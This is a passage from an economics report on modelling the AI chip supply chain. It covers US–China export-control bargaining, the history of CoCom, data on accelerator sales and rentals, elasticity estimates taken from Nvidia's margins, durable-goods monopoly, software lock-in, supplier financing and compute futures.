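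10 ≤ 20 × δ / (1 − δ)

where δ is the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year. This holds whenever δ is at least one third, so even fairly impatient governments would keep the truce.

If one government diversifies its suppliers and its loss from the other side's controls falls from 30 to 12, it holds back only if δ is at least five sixths. If the United States had plenty of gallium and rare earths from outside China, it would have less reason to hold back on chip controls. China can anticipate this, which gives it a reason to use its leverage before that leverage weakens.

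Recent events do not fit strict retaliation. The American rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, and five days later China extended its suspension of the gallium ban. China may have considered the rule too minor to answer, or it may have valued the trade talks more. The defence bill would be a bigger provocation, and both suspensions end in January. Beijing denounced the chip measures in July, when American lawmakers moved to add them to the bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

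### Cheating in OPEC and defection from CoCom

OPEC's members profit from cooperating, so they can punish cheating simply by ceasing to cooperate. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia cut its output from about 10 million barrels a day to less than 4 million while other members exceeded their quotas. Saudi Arabia then stopped defending the price and raised production, which contributed to the price collapse of 1986 and hurt the members that had cheated along with other producers.

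Members of an export-control coalition lose money by cooperating, and they share the security they gain with countries that don't join. In the three-seller example, a seller that breaks a cartel agreement raises its profit by 278, from 833 to 1,111. A seller of a substitute that breaks an embargo gains 2,500. The coalition cannot punish that seller by selling more, since the extra sales would supply the embargo's target.

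The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) relied on voluntary cooperation for 45 years. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc, and its members came to include Japan and most NATO countries. They had no treaty, only what they called a "gentlemen's agreement", and met in Paris to negotiate the lists of banned goods. In 1987, American investigators found that Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which it used to make much quieter submarine propellers.

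Estimates of CoCom's effect are modest. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, judged in 1978 that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The CIA revealed soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* attributes much of the gap to the Soviet economy being bad at using foreign technology, a weakness China's economy does not share.

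CoCom's lists also tended to grow. A 1976 report commissioned by the Pentagon argued for controlling the know-how to make products as well as the products themselves, which brought far more civilian trade under control. American controls on China have similarly expanded from chips to the machines that make them, then to servicing and rented computing power. Each extension costs the allies more sales and so gives them more reason to defect.

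When allies would not follow, the United States sometimes applied its own law to their companies. In 1982 it tried to stop European firms from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the firms to honour their contracts, and the United States dropped the ban within five months. CoCom disbanded in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and lets each decide what to export.

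Today's coalition has some advantages over CoCom. It needs only a few governments, and some of its products have no substitute. Its machines also depend on their makers' engineers and spare parts, so a government can still act after a sale, which explains the MATCH Act's emphasis on servicing. The act would also write punishment into law by restoring American jurisdiction if an ally weakened its controls. But the allies sell much more to China than they sold to the Soviet Union, and the threat of punishment did not work in 1982, when European governments thought the pipeline was worth more to them than American goodwill.

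## Choosing the numbers and testing the model

The examples so far have used invented figures for demand, cost and capacity. To replace them with real ones, a modeller needs to know how much computing power each firm sells, at what price and cost, how much more it could make, and how strongly buyers respond to price. Public sources are fairly good on sales and improving on capacity. No comparable source covers how buyers of accelerators respond to price, so the modeller has to infer it.

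### Where the figures come from

- Sales, prices and shares: Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sell each quarter, and the average price.
- Costs: company accounts give gross margins. For foundries, the research firm Omdia and the industry association SEMI compile wafer prices, capacity and factory spending.
- Capacity: Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* covers the HBM, packaging and advanced logic in each accelerator, so a modeller can convert a factory's output into a maximum number of accelerators.
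- Location: a database described in Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records. It puts 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China.
- Ownership: Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* divides the chips among the large cloud companies and other owners, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates.

The sales figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform, then multiplies by the number of chips sold. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In most of the 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The Amazon estimates are the least reliable, and the Nvidia estimates are the most reliable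 because the company has disclosed shipments of two generations of chips.

When a chip runs a finished AI model for users, its speed depends on its memory and its links to other chips, as well as on how many operations it can perform per second. Li accounts for these factors in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times, compared with 2.6 times when capacity is measured in 8-bit operations. Any elasticity a modeller estimates from these quantities will therefore depend on the choice of unit.

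Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips are what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin. For Google's TPUs, it has used what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, because Google used to keep the chips for itself. A modeller who treated both as market prices would make Google look like a very cheap competitor.

Wafers probably need different treatment from packaging and memory. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic. Accelerator designers can therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but packaging has few other buyers to outbid. A model could treat memory and packaging as hard limits, and wafers as an input whose price rises with AI demand.

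### Who rents which chips

The largest gap in the data is the rental market. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) began to fill it in September with estimates for five developers as of the end of 2025.

| Developer | Computing power used, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
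| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The intervals are too wide to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind used more. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but these totals don't show which chips each rents from which cloud, or at what price. There is even less public information about Chinese companies that rent abroad. Without these details, nobody can calculate the margins at the cloud stage or say how much computing power the American rule of November 2026 will cut off.

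### Inferring elasticity from a margin

If a seller behaves as in the Cournot model, its margin gives away the elasticity of demand. Let *b* be the amount by which one extra unit lowers the price. A Cournot seller with sales of *q* stops where *P* − *bq* = *c*, so its margin as a fraction of the price is *bq*/*P*. The elasticity of demand is *P*/(*bQ*), where *Q* is the sales of all firms. Combining the two gives

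(*P* − *c*) / *P* = (*q* / *Q*) / elasticity

or margin = share / elasticity. This is the formula that linked margins to the HHI in the three-seller example, applied to a single firm.

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent last quarter. Its market share depends on the measure. Akimitsu puts it at about 86 percent of the accelerator market, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia about half of the accelerators sold by late 2025 and over 66 percent of their computing power.

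| Measure of Nvidia's share | Share | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator market | 86% | 1.15 |
| Computing power of all chips sold by late 2025 | 66% | 0.88 |
| Number of chips sold by late 2025 | 50% | 0.67 |

In the first row, a 10 percent price rise would cut purchases by about 11 percent and reduce buyers' total spending. In the last, it would cut purchases by about 7 percent and increase total spending. The two lower rows describe chips accumulated over several years, so they are a poor guide to current sales. Current shares may also be changing quickly. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

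A better measure of Nvidia's share would not rescue the calculation, because the formula fails when capacity is full. Take the three chipmakers after demand jumped to *P* = 160 − *Q*, when they could sell only 60 units and the price went to 100. Each has a third of the market and, at a full cost of 20, a margin of 80 percent. The formula gives an elasticity of 0.42. The true elasticity at that point on the demand curve is 100/60, or 1.67, four times as high. The correct condition is

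*P* − *bq* = *c* + *μ*

where *μ* is the scarcity rent on one more unit of capacity, here 60. An outsider sees the price and perhaps the cost, but not *μ*.

For Nvidia, the size of this error depends on which firms collect the scarcity rent. If TSMC and the memory makers charged Nvidia the full scarcity value of their output, that value would be part of Nvidia's costs and the formula would work. TSMC, at least, seems to charge much less than that, so Nvidia's margin probably includes some of the rent, and buyers are probably more sensitive to price than the table implies.

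Gross margin leaves out Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research and were $9.2 billion for the quarter. Leaving out research is strictly correct, since designing a chip costs the same however many Nvidia sells. But Nvidia has to keep designing new chips to hold its share, so some of these expenses are a cost of staying in the market. If all of them counted as a cost of sales, the margin would be 67 percent and the elasticity in the first row 1.29. Research also improves the product. If a better chip sells more units at a higher price, the demand curve has shifted, and its slope cannot be estimated from two years of prices and quantities.

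### Estimated models of chip manufacturing

As of December 2026, no published model appears to join the stages of the AI compute chain as the World Gas Model joins producers, pipelines and consumers. The nearest models cover chip manufacturing. In *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, Zhuo and Tiew looked for earlier studies that model competition between chipmakers under several policies and named two. One, by Goldberg and colleagues, detects hidden subsidies to chipmakers.

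The other is in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024). In each period of this model, at most one of five foundries, chosen at random, decides how much to spend trying to reach the next generation of chipmaking. All the firms then build capacity in the United States, China or the rest of the world before learning whether trade has broken down. If it has, buyers in each region can get chips only from local factories.

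Miao also estimated how wafer buyers respond to price. In a plain regression, a rise in demand can look like a response to price, so Miao used the price of very old 500-nanometre chips. These need similar materials to advanced chips but have different customers, so their price should reflect costs and not the demand for advanced chips. The resulting elasticity is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.41, compared with 0.78 from a plain regression with the same controls.

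This may be the best estimate of price sensitivity for any stage of the chain, but it comes from data that end in 2023 and cover wafers bought mostly for phones and computers. Combined with TSMC's 75 percent share, it implies a margin of 50 percent, while TSMC reported 66 percent. Full factories, TSMC's larger share of the most advanced chips, or both could explain the difference.

Miao then estimated research costs from how often each firm reached a new generation between 2010 and 2023. A follower pays 22 percent of the leader's cost for the same research effort, because it can learn from the leader's work. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 92 percent, so followers may get a very large discount or almost none.

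The model's main use is to find the best American subsidy for building factories. When trade is open, chips from subsidised American factories lower prices everywhere while American taxpayers bear the cost, so the best subsidy is small. When trade may break down, those factories are worth more to American buyers.

| Chance that trade breaks down | Best US subsidy | Gain to US consumers, after the subsidy's cost |
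|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| 35% | 25% | 6% |

The second row matches the 25 percent tax credit in the CHIPS Act of 2022. But the risk applies to every period, so trade would have to break down more than a third of the time to justify the credit. Miao's baseline risk, drawn from data on geopolitical risk, is 20 percent. The calculation ignores jobs and military uses, which could justify a larger subsidy at a lower risk.

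The CHIPS Act also limits what companies that take its money may build in China. Miao simulated a version in which TSMC and Samsung cannot build there at all. If trade breaks down, China's SMIC has the whole Chinese market to itself, so better technology is worth more to it. At a 20 percent risk of a breakdown, the ban raises SMIC's gain from moving from 7-nanometre to 5-nanometre chips by 113 percent. The ban would therefore slow SMIC only if it also more than doubled SMIC's research costs by cutting it off from foreign know-how. Miao did not estimate how much the ban would raise those costs. This is the same mechanism as in the example where an export ban protects a local rival, and Chinese suppliers' response to the 2007 controls makes it plausible.

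Miao checked the model by simulating the industry's technological progress 10,000 times, and the average path was close to the real one. This is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the model was estimated on data from the same years. Zhuo and Tiew point out that the model lets firms choose their capacity anew each period. It therefore cannot reproduce a shortage that lasts because factories take years to build.

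Zhuo and Tiew handle capacity differently. They have data on individual orders and factories from 2004 to 2015, and in their model a buyer asks for bids from every foundry with spare capacity. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100, foundry A's cost is 40 and foundry B's is 55. If both have spare capacity, A wins at a price of about 55. If B is full, A charges 100. A shortage can therefore nearly double the price even if no one's costs change.

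They used the model to ask what would have happened if TSMC had built Fab 14, a large factory in Taiwan, in the United States. Construction and equipment would have cost $1.2 billion more, which subsidies on the scale of the CHIPS Act could roughly cover. TSMC would also have earned $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion less, mostly in later years, when more foundries could make the same chips and higher American costs mattered more. With American tariffs on imported chips, the American site would instead have earned $5.9 billion more than the Taiwanese one.

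The tariff result assumes that buyers order the same number of chips whatever the price, so they absorb the tariff. Miao estimates that in the same industry a 10 percent price rise cuts orders by about 15 percent. If Miao is right, a tariff would shrink TSMC's American sales, and $5.9 billion is not a reliable estimate of the value of moving. The two studies are closer on costs. Miao puts the cost of building capacity in the United States 7.5 percent above East Asia's before subsidies, and Zhuo and Tiew find that TSMC's production cost is about 9 percent lower in Taiwan than it would be in North America.

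### One set of data, several explanations

A modeller who knows the price, the cost and the shares still has to assume how sellers respond to one another. In the three-seller example, firms with a cost of 20 sell 60 units at a price of 40. Cournot behaviour with a demand elasticity of two thirds fits those figures, but so do other combinations. If each seller counts only half of the revenue it loses by lowering the price (δ = ½ in the gas models), the elasticity must be one third. If the three act as one firm, it must be 2. If they take the price as given and their factories are full at 60 units, any elasticity fits.

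The explanations lead to different predictions when conditions change. Suppose the cost rises from 20 to 26, perhaps because memory becomes more expensive, and demand is linear in each case.

| Explanation | Units sold | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot sellers | 55.5 | 44.5 | 2,470 |
| Sellers halfway between Cournot and competitive | 57.4 | 45.1 | 2,592 |
| Secret cartel | 51 | 43 | 2,193 |
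| Competitive sellers at full capacity | 60 | 40 | 2,400 |

Even after a modeller settles on one explanation, the model may have more than one solution. Baltensperger, Füchslin and colleagues (2015), in *Multiplicity of equilibria in conjectural variations models of natural gas markets*, examined this problem with a model of the 2012 world gas market that has 50 countries or regions and, like the World Gas Model, a δ for each trader in each market. They computed the highest and lowest value each quantity could take while satisfying all the conditions.

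Prices and total production each had only one possible value, as did individual sales wherever δ was above zero. When all traders were competitive, however, Russia's winter sales to Germany could vary by 186 million cubic metres a day, compared with German consumption of 293 million a day that winter. Pipeline and storage flows could vary even when traders had market power.

For example, suppose two clouds each have a cost of 20. If both take the price as given, users buy 80 units at 20. Neither cloud makes a profit on any unit, so a split of 80 and 0 satisfies every condition, as does 40 and 40. If each cloud instead has a δ of 0.01, the only solution is about 39.8 units each, and the price barely moves. Baltensperger and colleagues suggest using a small δ like this because real traders spread their sales among customers. This gives a single answer, but the equal split comes from the modeller's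 assumption, not from data. A competitive model of cloud services could therefore predict the total computing power and its price correctly but be useless for predicting which cloud serves which developer. The public data are also weakest on that question.

### A routine for testing

A test should make the model predict figures that the modeller did not use to build it:

1. Fit the model to one year, say 2025, choosing the elasticity and δ that best match prices, quantities and margins.
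2. Predict the next year using only what was public at the end of the first. Then repeat the prediction with the capacity and export rules that the second year turned out to have.
3. Do the same with a competitive version (δ = 0), and with a simple trend.
4. Repeat everything with lower and higher elasticities, fitted separately for each version.

The two predictions in step 2 separate errors due to bad inputs from those due to bad assumptions about behaviour. Seeliger's gas forecasts, for example, missed the shale boom because of bad inputs. If a chip model predicts poorly with the information available in 2025 but well with the actual capacity of 2026, its assumptions about behaviour may still be sound.

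Extending the recent trend is a demanding benchmark for the model. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A model that predicts quantities no more accurately than multiplying last year's figure by 2.5 adds nothing to a forecast of them, though it might still be useful for questions that extending the trend cannot answer, such as the effect of a ban.

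Fitting each version separately in step 4 keeps the comparison fair, unlike Growitsch and colleagues' test of their gas model, which probably favoured the Cournot version. For accelerators, a range of 0.7 to 2 would cover the estimates above and allow for some scarcity rent in Nvidia's margin.

Revenue and gross margin make better tests than the number of chips sold. In the cost example, the four explanations predict sales of between 51 and 60 units, a gap too small to detect when estimates of real sales are uncertain by a factor of two. Their predictions for revenue differ by up to 18 percent, and companies report revenue precisely. Nvidia's next figures are due soon. For the current quarter, besides the fall in gross margin already mentioned, it expects revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3 percent, and no sales of data-centre chips to China, according to secwatch.observer. A modeller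 would have to correct for the quarter being a week longer than usual.

In a shortage, when every factory is full, Cournot and competitive sellers both sell everything they can make at whatever price clears the market, so we cannot use 2026 sales to distinguish them. They would invest differently, however. After the jump in demand to *P* = 160 − *Q*, competitive chipmakers would expand to 140 units, three Cournot sellers to 105 and a single owner to 70. Real chipmakers are now deciding how many factories to open in 2027 and 2028, and those numbers will be a better test of a model of the chain than this year's sales.

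## Features of AI chips that gas and oil models leave out

AI chips differ from gas in four ways that matter for modelling. An accelerator works for years, whereas gas is burned once and has to be bought again. Chips also change from one year to the next, different sellers' chips are not interchangeable, and many buyers do not pay for them out of their own income. A model that ignores these differences will produce errors, often in a direction the modeller can predict.

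### Chips that stay in use

In a gas model, an export ban leaves foreign buyers without gas from the first day. After a ban on accelerators, they still have every chip they bought before it. How much this helps them depends on how fast their purchases were growing. Suppose chips last five years and purchases, measured in computing power, grow by a factor *g* each year. The newest year's purchases then make up

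1 / (1 + 1/*g* + 1/*g*² + 1/*g*³ + 1/*g*⁴)

of the installed total. The last two columns compare a country under a ban with the same country if its purchases had kept growing.

| Yearly growth in purchases | Newest year's share of installed power | Left after one year of a ban | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Doubling | 52% | 48% | 23% |
| 2.5 times | 61% | 39% | 15% |
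| Tripling | 67% | 33% | 11% |

New computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, after a year a ban would leave a country with 39 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have had, not counting smuggled or locally made chips. It would still have more than 98 percent of the computing power it started with, because only its oldest chips would have worn out. The country would therefore fall behind quickly in a race to build larger systems but could keep running its existing AI services.

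The assumed chip life of five years hardly matters while growth is this fast. The newest year's share of the compute in use is 64 percent if chips last three years and 60 percent if they last ten. If growth stopped, the shares would be 33 and 10 percent, so a ban would work much more slowly after the boom than during it.

Because chips are long-lived, their sales also swing more than their use. Suppose users have 100 units of computing power, 61 of them bought in the past year. If they want 250 units next year, they have to buy about 152. If they want only 150, they buy 52, so sales fall by 15 percent in a year when use grows by half. A gas model would treat the fall in sales as a drop in demand.

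A model can account for the durability of chips by drawing the demand curve for the installed stock instead of for sales. Each year's stock is last year's, minus the chips that wear out, plus new purchases. A chip's price is the discounted value of the rent that buyers expect it to earn. *Monopoly Power can be Disadvantageous* (Karp, 1995) uses equations of this kind for a mineral that remains in use after extraction.

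### Competing with past sales

A seller of durable goods competes with the goods it has already sold. The economist Ronald Coase illustrated the consequence in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) with the example of someone who owns all the land in the United States. After selling some of it at the monopoly price, the owner would gain by selling more at a lower price. Buyers can foresee this, so they wait for the price to fall.

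Suppose a market lasts two years and a single seller makes chips for 20 each. Every chip lasts two years, and users will pay 100 − *K* a year for each chip when *K* chips are in use. Nobody discounts the future. The seller's best plan is to sell 45 chips in the first year at 110, which covers two years' use at 55 a year, for a profit of 4,050. But in the second year it could make another 17.5 chips, sell them at 37.5 and gain about 306. Buyers who expect this won't pay 110. The most the seller can then earn is 3,600, by selling 40 chips at 100 in the first year and 20 more at 40 in the second.

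If the seller rented the chips out, it would itself bear the loss in their value, so it would have no reason to make more and would earn the full 4,050. According to EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, a monopolist of a durable good usually earns more by renting than by selling.

Coase's more extreme conclusion was that if the seller can cut its price quickly enough, the price falls to cost at once and the monopoly profit disappears. This is unlikely to happen to Nvidia. McAfee and Wiseman (2008), in *Capacity Choice Counters the Coase Conjecture*, showed that even a tiny cost of capacity lets the seller keep at least 29.8 percent of the monopoly profit, because buyers know that the seller won't build a huge factory to serve the last few customers. Accelerators need expensive packaging and memory capacity, so their makers could not flood the market.

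Coase also assumed a very large number of buyers. Bagnoli, Salant and Swierzbinski (1989), in *Durable-Goods Monopoly with Discrete Demand*, found that with a finite number of buyers, his conclusion can fail and renting can lose its advantage. This objection applies to accelerators, since five companies held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

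In a model like the World Gas Model, every trader fixes its plan for all periods at the start. If a modeller added durable chips without changing this, the seller would in effect promise not to make more chips in the second year, and the model would overstate the seller's profit in the example by 12.5 percent.

A single-year model can also overstate the seller's cost. In the first year of the example, the seller supplies 40 chips at a price of 100, and each extra chip lowers the price by 1.5. The Cournot condition then implies a cost of 100 − (40 × 1.5) = 40, twice the true cost of 20. The extra 20 is the profit the seller would lose next year by selling one more chip now. If the modeller knows the cost and infers the elasticity instead, as with Nvidia's margin, ignoring that future loss makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

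### Quality and falling costs

An oil producer can leave its oil in the ground until the price rises, whereas in the chip market the buyer gains by waiting. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five. At these rates, the same computing power costs about 29 percent less each year. With interest at 10 percent, a buyer who would pay 100 today could therefore save 29 on the price and earn 10 in interest by waiting a year, so buying now is worthwhile only if the first year's use is worth at least 39.

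The gain is much smaller for work that depends on moving data. Memory bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so bandwidth per dollar improved by about 7 percent a year.

A model that counts chips will understate supply growth, and one that assumes that costs rise as they do in oil extraction will predict prices that are too high. In the third quarter of 2026, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled while the number of chips rose by only about 65 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip generations also change quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that by January 2026 the H100, a 2022 chip, brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue.

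The Cournot model can account for chip quality by measuring output in computing power instead of chips. Suppose the three sellers in the running example can switch to a new chip that costs 15 percent more and does 62 percent more work. The cost per unit of computing power falls from 20 to about 14. If all three switch, each earns 460 instead of 400. If only one does, it earns 593 and the other two earn 344 each, so each seller has a strong incentive to switch early.

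The model should also explain how fast quality improves. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) explains this for personal-computer processors from 1993 to 2004. In its model, Intel and AMD each choose a price and a research budget every quarter. Research either raises the quality of a firm's chip by one step or fails, and it succeeds more easily for a firm that is behind. Consumers compare the new chips with the one they own and know that better ones are coming.

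Goettler and Gordon estimated that innovation would have been 4.2 percent faster if Intel had been a monopolist. Most buyers already had a computer, so Intel had to improve its chips to sell more of them, and without AMD it could have charged more for the improvement. But prices would have been 50 percent higher, and consumers would have been $12 billion a year worse off. When Goettler and Gordon changed the model so that firms ignored how current sales affect future demand, the two firms together innovated faster than a monopolist.

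AI would not necessarily progress faster if Nvidia had no rivals. In the same model, competition speeds up innovation when enough new customers enter the market. In 2004, 82 percent of computer purchases were replacements, whereas most accelerators now add to their buyers' stock. Accelerator buyers don't fit the model's case exactly, because the same few companies buy more each year and the model allows each consumer only one processor. Still, the growing accelerator market seems closer to the case in which competition helps.

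A fixed limit on chip performance also becomes stricter as the best chips improve, whereas a gas quota allows the same amount of heat every year. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that loosening the American rules could reduce the performance gap between the best chips and those available to a restricted country from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. If chip speed doubles every 1.43 years, the gap would fall from about six and a half years of progress to about two and a half.

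### Lock-in and favoured customers

Gas models assume that buyers take the cheapest supply they can reach. Applied to AI chips, this assumption overstates the success of Nvidia's rivals. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best AMD and Intel chips had come closer to Nvidia's without seriously threatening its lead. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's report, projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 percent of the AI chips that research papers mention this year. That figure covers only published research, and the largest AI developers disclose little about their hardware.

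Software written for one company's chips can let that company charge more than its costs, even when a rival has ample capacity. Suppose two designers with ample capacity compete on price and each has a cost of 20. Without software lock-in, the price is 20. If it costs customers 10 per chip to move their software, the established designer can charge almost 30 and keep them. This premium shrinks if rewriting software becomes cheaper, perhaps because AI does the work. Goettler and Gordon include a simple version of lock-in, a fixed preference for each brand that applies when a consumer buys.

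Buyers of durable products also care whether the supplier will still exist in five years. Grigolon and Sovinsky (2026) study Intel and AMD with a model where customers update their views of a supplier's prospects. A small supplier that looks weak can lose sales for that reason alone, which weakens it further. Grigolon and Sovinsky also discuss contracts whose terms depend on how much a customer buys from competitors. These contracts can shut out a rival even when its chip is good.

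Goettler and Gordon simulated exclusive deals of this sort by closing part of the market to AMD. Innovation peaked when AMD was shut out of half the market, and consumers did best, by a small margin, when it was shut out of 40 percent. The simulation used the same market of replacement buyers, so it is weak support for exclusive deals in AI chips.

Even without exclusive contracts, chips may not go to whoever would pay most. When demand jumped to *P* = 160 − *Q* in the running example, the 60 available units sold for 100. If the sellers instead charge only 40 to keep their customers' goodwill, buyers want 120 units, and somebody has to choose who gets the 60. Those units are worth 7,800 to their users if they go to the buyers who value them most, but about 6,000 if the buyers are chosen at random.

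A model that gives every unit to the highest bidder will therefore be wrong about who has computing power. It will also be wrong about demand, because the price of 40 and the quantity of 60 aren't on the demand curve. A modeller can instead give each customer a fixed allocation, which works like a pipeline of limited capacity. The congestion fee is then the amount above the list price that the customer would pay.

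Prices for identical computing power vary between customers. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said that two companies could pay very different amounts without either knowing who had the better deal (Cailian Press, *AI算力开启金融化时代*, 2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the advertised price of renting an H100 was $3.53 an hour and the transaction price was $2.74. The two figures come from different samples, so the gap is only a rough measure of discounts.

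### Suppliers who finance their customers

Several chip designers now invest in the companies that use their chips, whereas in a gas model demand does not depend on the seller's money. The table lists the main deals with the terms the companies announced.

| Date | Supplier and customer | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Nvidia and CoreWeave, a cloud company | Nvidia will pay for capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, until 2032, under an order worth $6.3 billion |
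| September 2025 | Nvidia and OpenAI | Letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installs its systems |
| October 2025 | AMD and OpenAI | OpenAI will install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and can earn up to 160 million AMD shares |
| November 2025 | Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $10 billion from Nvidia and $5 billion from Microsoft; Anthropic commits to $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
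| February 2026 | AMD and Meta | Meta will install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and can earn up to 160 million AMD shares |
| February 2026 | Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia invests $30 billion |

Large margins make such deals attractive. With a gross margin of about 75 percent, Nvidia spends about $25 to make chips that it sells for $100, so selling on credit pays off if the customer has more than a one in four chance of paying. This applies only when the seller has spare capacity. In a shortage, the seller could sell the same chips for cash, so the investment has to bring something else, such as a share of the customer's growth or a reason for the customer not to switch. The shares AMD gives customers work more like a rebate, which can compensate them for the cost of moving their software.

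A modeller who treats a supplier's sales to AI companies it has invested in as ordinary demand will overestimate demand and underestimate how far it could fall. If those companies' revenue disappoints, the supplier's sales and the value of its investments will fall together. Even the largest buyers are running short of their own cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

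Repairing the model means giving each buyer a budget and a chance of default, and letting the supplier choose how much to lend. Clayton and colleagues' model of government threats already includes goods sold on credit to firms that might not pay, so the equations exist. Nobody appears to have used them to explain chip sales.

### Demand that rests on forecasts

A gas buyer needs to know what gas is worth this winter, but a chip's value depends on rents several years away. Suppose a chip rents for 40 this year and buyers expect the rent to fall 30 percent a year for the rest of its five-year life. Ignoring interest, the chip is worth 111. If buyers come to expect 50 percent a year, its value drops to 78, though its current rent and use have not changed.

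Something like this may have happened in autumn 2026. AI shares had fallen by 23 November, according to DIGITIMES, yet accelerator rents rose that month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the last week of the month, rent for the B200 rose 4.7 percent to $9.52 an hour, while rent for the newer B300 fell 5.7 percent to $10.85.

Rising rents and falling share prices are consistent with a shortage now and doubts about later years, but they don't prove either. Share prices also respond to interest rates and politics, and short-term rents cover only part of the market. OpenAI, for example, reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

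In the market for AI models, a modeller could easily mistake growth for a response to price. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reported that paid use of large models rose 79 percent from October to November while the average price fell 39 percent. The ratio of these changes, in logarithms, gives an elasticity of about 1.2, close to the value implied by Nvidia's margin and its share of the accelerator market. But much of the extra use would probably have come without a price cut, because spending had already grown 40 percent in the previous month. Customers may also have switched to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no seller changes its prices.

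Futures would help to separate current scarcity from expectations. A futures contract sets a price today for a later date, so a series of them shows what traders expect rents to be. Dina reported in August that CME Group, an American exchange company, planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rents on 5 October 2026, each covering a month's rental of one chip. The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had not approved them by that date, as Campbell had predicted in *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*. Its review ran until 9 November. *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that other exchanges were still seeking approval for their own contracts on 18 November.

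With a futures price for each coming year, a modeller could add up the expected rents and compare the total with what buyers pay for a chip. But futures prices include a reward for bearing risk, and a contract on the H100 gives little information about chips not yet designed. Until such prices exist, a modeller can run the model under several scenarios with different probabilities, as Egging did for gas.

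### Wells, contracts and earlier booms

Long contracts and investment booms are not new to energy markets. Gas companies signed long contracts, and drillers have often borrowed heavily based on forecasts that turned out to be wrong. An oil economist might add that wells produce for decades. Energy modellers have also had to deal with buyers who could not switch, such as a power station that burns only one fuel.

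Gas and oil models are weaker on durability, because buyers own their chips and keep them if the designer stops selling, whereas an exporter owns its wells and can cut off supply at once by shutting them. Electricity is a closer comparison. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, points out that AI services, like electricity, exist only at the moment of use. On this view, accelerators are like power stations, clouds like power companies, and Nvidia like a turbine maker. Devine and Siddiqui's Irish model includes large firms that build long-lived plants, but no turbine maker with market power.

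| Missing feature | Published model to start from | What it lacks for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Installed stock | Karp | Quality that improves |
| Pricing against past sales, and quality | Goettler and Gordon | Capacity limits, and buyers with many chips |
| Customers closed to a rival | Goettler and Gordon | A reason why they are closed |
| Sales on credit | Clayton and colleagues | Suppliers that own shares in their customers |
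| Uncertain future demand | Egging | Buyers who own the durable equipment |

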